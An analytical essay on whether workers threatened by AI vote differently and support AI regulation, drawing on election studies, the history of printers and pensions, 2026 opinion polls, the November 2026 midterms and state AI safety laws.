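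What people expect from AI may matter more than their exposure to it. An accountant who expects AI to do the dull half of the job has the same exposure score as one who expects to lose the job entirely. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* supports this explanation. It finds that educated people who feel vulnerable to technology differ in their party preferences, and it questions the usual view that educated people benefit from technological change. If expectations are the main reason for the disagreement, Lall's results could reverse as more educated workers lose work.

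The American study, by Antoniades and colleagues, uses a different measure, the share of job advertisements that mention AI skills. It compares the presidential elections of 2020 and 2024. An increase of about 0.1 percentage points in that share was associated with a 3.4-point gain for the Democrats relative to other counties. The Democrats lost votes nationally in 2024, so in many places this relative gain would have meant a smaller loss.

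Hiring alone probably does not explain such a large effect from so few advertisements. AI jobs probably also appear in counties that are doing well for other reasons. The researchers allowed for robots, imports, Covid-19 and other local changes, and used the period from 2016 to 2020, before most firms had adopted AI, as a check. They also found signs that AI jobs attracted more educated people, who are more likely to vote Democratic. But job advertisements do not measure displacement. If a company replaces ten illustrators with an image generator and hires nobody, its county's measured exposure does not rise.

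The Democrats also held the presidency in 2024, and Antoniades and colleagues think that moderate voters rewarded them for a strong local economy. If so, the result had less to do with left and right than with which party was in power. Voters in the robot study may also have judged the government by their local economy, since the Democrats held the presidency in 2016 and lost support in places where robots had probably eliminated jobs. A presidential election under a Republican government would be a better test, because AI hiring should then help the Republicans.

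None of the three studies covers the 2026 elections, when AI was much more capable and candidates were talking about it. The evidence so far suggests that people who gain from a technology usually vote differently from people who lose from it, and research on early AI has mostly covered people who had gained or expected to. It does not yet support a prediction that AI will push voters in general to the right or left.

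### What about craft workers?

None of these studies looks at craft workers separately. Robot studies are an especially poor guide to the printing trades. More than 70 percent of the robots in the main international data are in the car industry, according to Gallego and Kurer, and the data leave out software, which did most of the damage to typesetting. The European figures that Frey and colleagues used group printing with wood and paper.

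The British study includes software, but it measures investment for each industry as a whole, so the newspaper compositors who lost their work and the journalists who took it over would have had the same score. Surveys of current jobs also miss this kind of loss, because a former compositor who now drives a van appears in them as a driver.

Printers with guaranteed jobs most resemble the routine workers in Kurer's study who stayed in their jobs. Both groups had secure pay in a shrinking occupation with falling status. If craft workers react the same way, these printers should have become more open to nostalgic, socially conservative politics. Their attempts to keep women out of the trade make that plausible, but most of Kurer's workers had not spent years in an apprenticeship or belonged to a union as strong as the printers'.

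A strong union could have changed how workers voted. Gallego and Kurer cite an American study by Parolin, which found that routine workers in highly unionised places kept their earnings while their share of jobs fell faster than elsewhere. New York's printers made much the same bargain. If Stanig is correct about unions, those printers should have moved less towards the political right than non-union typesetters, who lost both their craft and their jobs. Comparing how the two groups voted would test this, but nobody seems to have done it.

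It is harder to predict how today's designers and illustrators will vote. Many designers gained from computers, so in the 1990s they probably resembled the satisfied workers in the British study. But Kurer's results suggest that people who actually lose work make economic demands, so a freelancer who has now lost half a year's commissions might want unemployment benefits or payment for training data. Schöll and Kurer also report that people in cultural occupations and in jobs that involve dealing with people tend to hold progressive views. Illustrators therefore seem unlikely to move to the radical right in large numbers, although some might stop voting or change parties.

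The visual trades are too small to decide a national election alone. AI would also have to affect office workers, programmers and many others at the same time, and they would have to agree on what they wanted.

### From the Linotype to old-age pensions

Displaced workers can also influence policy without changing parties. In *The Industrial Scrap Heap*, Ciafone (2025) traces how complaints about machines helped Americans win public old-age pensions. Printers were among the first to make the case.

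The International Typographical Union helped hand compositors learn the Linotype, and total employment recovered within a few years. But older printers often did not benefit from the recovery. Between 1895 and 1915, employers replaced many of them with younger men who were faster and had better eyesight. Others moved to less skilled jobs or took a union pension if they could get one. In a poem published in 1911, a 74-year-old man living in the union's home for retired printers wrote that "Old-timers are 'out'" while young compositors filled the columns "with haste".

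The union debated pensions at length in the first decade of the century. Many members blamed the speed at which employers ran the machines as much as the machines themselves. Steelworkers, machinists and weavers had similar complaints, and by the late 1920s people commonly spoke of "technological unemployment" among older workers.

Organised labour disagreed on a solution. Leaders of the American Federation of Labor distrusted the state and wanted unions to run their own pensions. The Federation's state branches campaigned for public pensions anyway, and several states introduced small schemes in the 1910s and 1920s. The Eagles, a fraternal society, helped widen the campaign. Its 4,000 members in Milwaukee persuaded 10,000 people to join a league for old-age pensions.

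Some employers supported pensions as a respectable way to remove older workers. In 1928 some members of the Taylor Society, which promoted Frederick Taylor's methods of scientific management, proposed setting aside part of the wealth from greater efficiency for workers past middle age. A reader of Braverman's critique of Taylorism would not expect this proposal, though pensions also made it easier for firms to hire younger, faster workers.

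The Great Depression led Congress to make these proposals national policy through the Social Security Act of 1935, which created federal old-age pensions. It is hard to tell how much the argument about machines contributed, since millions of people had lost their jobs for other reasons. Historians also disagree about how many older workers machines had displaced. Ciafone argues that the claim about machines was powerful partly because so many groups accepted it, including some that agreed on little else.

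The pensions compensated workers but did nothing to slow the spread of machines. They also left out many people whose work did not fit the image of the worn-out industrial worker. And they came slowly. A printer who lost his job to a Linotype in 1905, at age 60, would have been 90 when the law passed.

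## Does threatened work explain public support for regulating AI?

Far more people want rules for AI than have lost work to it. Some fear for their own jobs, but others worry about children, privacy, electricity bills, other people's jobs, or AI that nobody can control. Their reasons matter because different problems call for different rules. Safety tests for AI models, for example, would not bring back an illustrator's clients.

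### How worried are Americans?

In September 2026, 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly, according to an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 people reported by Labow (2026) in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

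A single poll can mislead because answers depend on the wording. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys of randomly chosen people that asked about AI in different ways. Many people chose a neutral answer when one was offered. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center, 37 percent were equally concerned and excited, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. The other four surveys also found more negative views than positive ones.

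Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up to answer, because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 percent in Pew's random sample.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65 percent of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Even among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43 percent thought so, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*. People can evidently want more regulation of AI without expecting to lose from it.

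Concern rose before AI had affected most people's work. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT. It has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since, although AI can now do much more of people's work. If threatened work were the main cause, concern should have kept growing. However, Pew's question does not measure how strongly people feel, so someone who was slightly worried in 2023 and is very worried now would give the same answer both times.

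### Whose jobs are people worried about?

Nearly 8 in 10 Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade and 6 percent expected it to increase them, according to a 2026 survey by Gallup and Bentley University reported in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78 percent thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers, though 71 percent also thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances.

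Expecting job losses in general is different from fearing for one's own job. YouGov (2026) found that more Americans expected AI to harm the economy than to help it, but that respondents were split on how it would affect their own lives. British surveys often ask about the country too. Think Digital Partners' *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption* (2026) reports that 69 percent of workers were concerned about the economic impact of AI job losses and 57 percent of people expected widespread unemployment. A nurse with a secure job could hold both views.

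For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who answered without first reading a political message, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene in automation and AI.

All respondents could give two arguments for or against intervention in their own words. About 30 percent mentioned job losses, while 39 percent gave other arguments against AI, such as security risks, harm to humanity or mistrust of AI companies. These figures probably overstate the usual importance of jobs, because almost half the respondents had just read a political speech that mentioned job losses.

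Young people's opinions also suggest that jobs are only part of the explanation. Gallup (2026) found that 47 percent of Americans under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 27 percent in 2024. Worry about jobs probably doesn't explain all of this increase, because CBS News found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect AI to reduce jobs, even though there are signs that employers are hiring fewer beginners.

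Concerns about education, privacy and human survival may also lead people to support regulating AI. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 64 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in education, up from 54 percent a year earlier. Most Americans also think AI will put their personal information at risk, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In a September Quinnipiac poll cited by Roser, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

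Economic worries still seem to come first when people have to choose. American voters leaned towards economic disruption when asked whether that or loss of human control worried them more, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*. But many people have more than one worry. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that the biggest worry was losing work to self-driving trucks, but also mentioned the film *The Terminator*. A teacher in Utah who regularly used AI at work wanted the government to protect children and privacy.

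### What happened when a politician talked about AI?

Battiston and colleagues also tested whether a politician could change people's minds. They randomly assigned respondents to read either a short speech by an invented politician or no speech. In the optimistic speech, the politician promised higher productivity and new jobs, and pledged to promote AI. In the pessimistic speech, the politician warned of fewer jobs and lower wages, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons", and pledged to protect workers. A balanced speech combined the two. The speeches named no party, so the experiment cannot show what happens when parties disagree about AI.

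Respondents then chose as many policies as they liked from a list of nine. Some policies would promote technology, such as tax credits for innovation, while others would restrain it, such as stricter regulation or a tax on firms that use robots. The list also had an option for education and training, and compensation policies that included higher unemployment benefits and a universal income.

The table shows how each speech changed support, in percentage points, compared with reading no speech. It covers the 10,877 respondents who said they had paid full attention. Changes of less than about 2 points could easily be due to chance.

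| Policy | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any political intervention | −1.5 | +5.5 | +7.8 |
| Tax on robots | −1.6 | +0.5 | +2.4 |
| Stricter regulation or breaking up big technology companies | +2.4 | +4.8 | +2.5 |
| Redistribution, such as unemployment benefits | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.7 |
| Education and training | +5.7 | +5.1 | +3.3 |
| Tax credits for innovation | +3.8 | +3.9 | +0.4 |

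The pessimistic speech clearly made people more likely to want politicians to act. It also slightly increased support for a tax on robots, which would discourage employers from replacing workers. But it increased support for regulating technology companies and for redistribution no more than the optimistic speech did. Thinking about AI at all seems to have increased support for both.

The speeches did not make people more willing to campaign. Without a speech, 45 percent were willing to sign one of three petitions about AI. The optimistic and balanced speeches each lowered that share by 3 to 4 points, and the pessimistic speech made no clear difference. Only about 3 percent of respondents went on to sign a petition online. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces people's willingness to mobilise, which could explain why parties had avoided the subject. That conclusion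 goes too far, because the pessimistic speech is closest to what someone campaigning for workers would say, and it did not clearly reduce willingness to sign.

When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people again about two months later, the speeches no longer affected which policies they supported.

None of the speeches significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. This supports the view that people were thinking mainly of the country, but the speeches were about the whole economy, and people may react differently when AI threatens work they do themselves. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anelli and others showed workers videos of AI doing the core task those workers performed most often in their occupation. The videos affected workers' support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, presumably by increasing it,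 but not their support for ordinary redistribution.

Illustrators whose clients have replaced them with image generators may want AI restrained because of what has happened to their own work, while most other people are reacting to what they have heard about AI.

### Helping others without limiting AI

People who find AI useful may want the government to help those who lose from it. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine*, tested this in July 2023 with 1,041 British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. The researchers asked about half of them to use ChatGPT for three work tasks and the rest to do the same tasks without it. The tasks were to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a difficult passage.

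Using ChatGPT did not make people more afraid of losing their jobs. They became 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to think that AI would benefit people like them and that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it.

Yet the same people came to support government help for workers more, especially training, and placed themselves further to the left politically. Haslberger and colleagues think these users expected to gain from AI but saw that others might lose. If so, a threat to other people's work can increase support for government help even among those who don't feel threatened.

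In the experiment, support for government training rose only among men. Men also became more supportive of unemployment benefits, while women's support for them fell by about the same amount. ChatGPT could do far less in July 2023 than AI can now, and an office worker who finds it helpful for one email may feel differently when an AI agent can finish a whole project.

An earlier Spanish experiment led by Aina Gallego had almost the opposite result. According to Haslberger and colleagues, people who were told about the risks of technology wanted to slow technological change but did not become more supportive of compensation. The two experiments suggest that people who learn about a threat may want to slow the technology, while people who find the technology useful may prefer to compensate those who lose. But the experiments took place in different countries and concerned different technologies,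 so other explanations are possible.

Few studies directly compare personal and national motives for supporting AI regulation. In *New Technology, New Employment Threat*, Grant, Green and Evans designed surveys in Britain and the United States to test whether people's exposure to AI at work affects their support for regulation more than their worries about the national economy or democracy do. Britain has a stronger tradition of government intervention in the economy, so comparing the two countries could also show whether people with similar worries want different things from their governments. The study's conference abstract gives no findings.

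### AI in the November 2026 elections

When Battiston and colleagues ran their experiment, party programmes and leaders' Facebook posts in all three countries rarely mentioned AI. But in the American elections of November 2026, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). Hendrix (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*, writes that technology policy is no longer a side issue in American elections.

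Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and observers disagree about how much AI contributed. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits voters' anxiety about AI and technology. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, reports an NBC exit poll that seems to contradict this, in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

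Hashim could still be right, since people can say AI was a major factor in their vote and still vote for the party they always choose. Most people also had little reason to switch parties over AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Research cited by Battiston and colleagues also found that promises to protect workers won candidates less support when the threat came from automation or AI than when it came from immigration or offshoring.

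The exit-poll question also combined AI with data centres, so it cannot separate people who feared for their jobs from people who feared higher electricity bills. Voters had a clearer choice in local referendums on data centres. Gage counts 41 of these measures in 10 states, and 40 of the measures went against the industry.

These votes are strong evidence that people will restrain AI companies when they get the chance, but weak evidence that threatened work is the reason. A town that refuses a data centre can protect its land and electricity supply, but its employers can still replace workers with AI that runs elsewhere.

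Support for regulation may also come to depend more on party. Pew found Democrats and Republicans about equally concerned about AI in 2025. By June 2026, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited. In a YouGov poll at about that time, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. The gap on a similar question was 22 points in the September AP-NORC poll, though differences in the polls' methods may explain some of the increase. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found a large gap in September, when 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

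If the partisan gap keeps growing, a Republican and a Democrat who do the same threatened job may want different things from the government. Threatened work would then predict support for regulation less well than it did when the parties said little about AI. Democrats and Republicans still agree on some goals. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of each wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

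### What workers want and what safety laws require

Threatened workers mostly ask for things that affect their own work and income. Illustrators want AI companies to ask permission before training on their pictures, and to pay for them. Unions ask for job protection or a say in how employers use AI.

American safety laws deal with a different problem, the catastrophic risks of AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. The largest of these developers must publish safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires safety frameworks but gives developers 72 hours to report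 incidents.

Under California's law, SB 53, a catastrophic risk is something like an AI-assisted attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Job losses do not count, however many there are. A company could follow the law while its model took over most of the country's photo retouching, and it would not have to pay the retouchers anything. Even the law's whistleblower protection is for people who work for AI developers, not people whose jobs AI might replace.

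Safety campaigners and artists both want AI companies to be more open, but about different things. Illustrators want to know whose pictures a company used for training. SB 53 requires companies to explain how they manage dangers, which they can do in a detailed safety framework without naming any of those artists.

Safety rules could still help some workers indirectly. If the government had to test and approve a powerful model before its release, people whose work it could do would have longer to adjust. But a few months' delay would be far shorter than the decades drafters had to adjust to CAD, and it would not affect the image generators that clients already use.

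### Does support for one carry over to the other?

Many people want both job protection and safety rules. If 80 percent of Americans think protecting workers is highly important and 80 percent think the same about human control of AI, at least 60 percent must hold both views, since at most 20 percent don't hold each one. But people in the AP-NORC poll could call any number of goals important, so their answers do not show which goal they would give up if they had to choose.

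We can learn even less about the overlap from other polls. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81 percent of American voters think it is essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for "AI regulation and job protection". Someone who cares about only one of these could easily agree. Annenberg's finding that most people think the government has done too little is also hard to interpret, because "regulation" could mean anything from safety tests to limits on chatbots in schools.

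The experiments are more useful here, and they suggest that support for protecting workers carries over only weakly to support for regulating AI. A warning about job losses made people more likely to want political intervention in general, but it didn't increase support for regulating technology companies any more than a cheerful speech about AI did. The British ChatGPT users wanted more help for workers but fewer limits on AI. The results from workers who watched the videos suggest that seeing AI do one's own job may have a stronger effect on support for regulation. None of these experiments specifically measured support for safety frameworks and incident reports, the main requirements of SB 53.

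Workers and safety campaigners can support the same law for different reasons, as unions and employers did when they backed old-age pensions. Limits on data centres could attract a similar alliance of residents worried about electricity, workers who want AI to spread more slowly, and people who fear what the most powerful models could do. Such limits could matter a great deal to AI companies. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned after the elections that temporary bans might affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity.

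An alliance like this could split when Congress has to write a law, because the allies would want different things in it. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a bill with tough safety standards, requiring the government to test and approve the most powerful models before release. He thinks Congress might also consider pausing data-centre construction or making developers strictly liable for harm. President Trump would still have to sign any such bill. None of these measures would guarantee anyone a job or pay artists for their pictures, so workers who want those things would need other laws or enforceable contracts.
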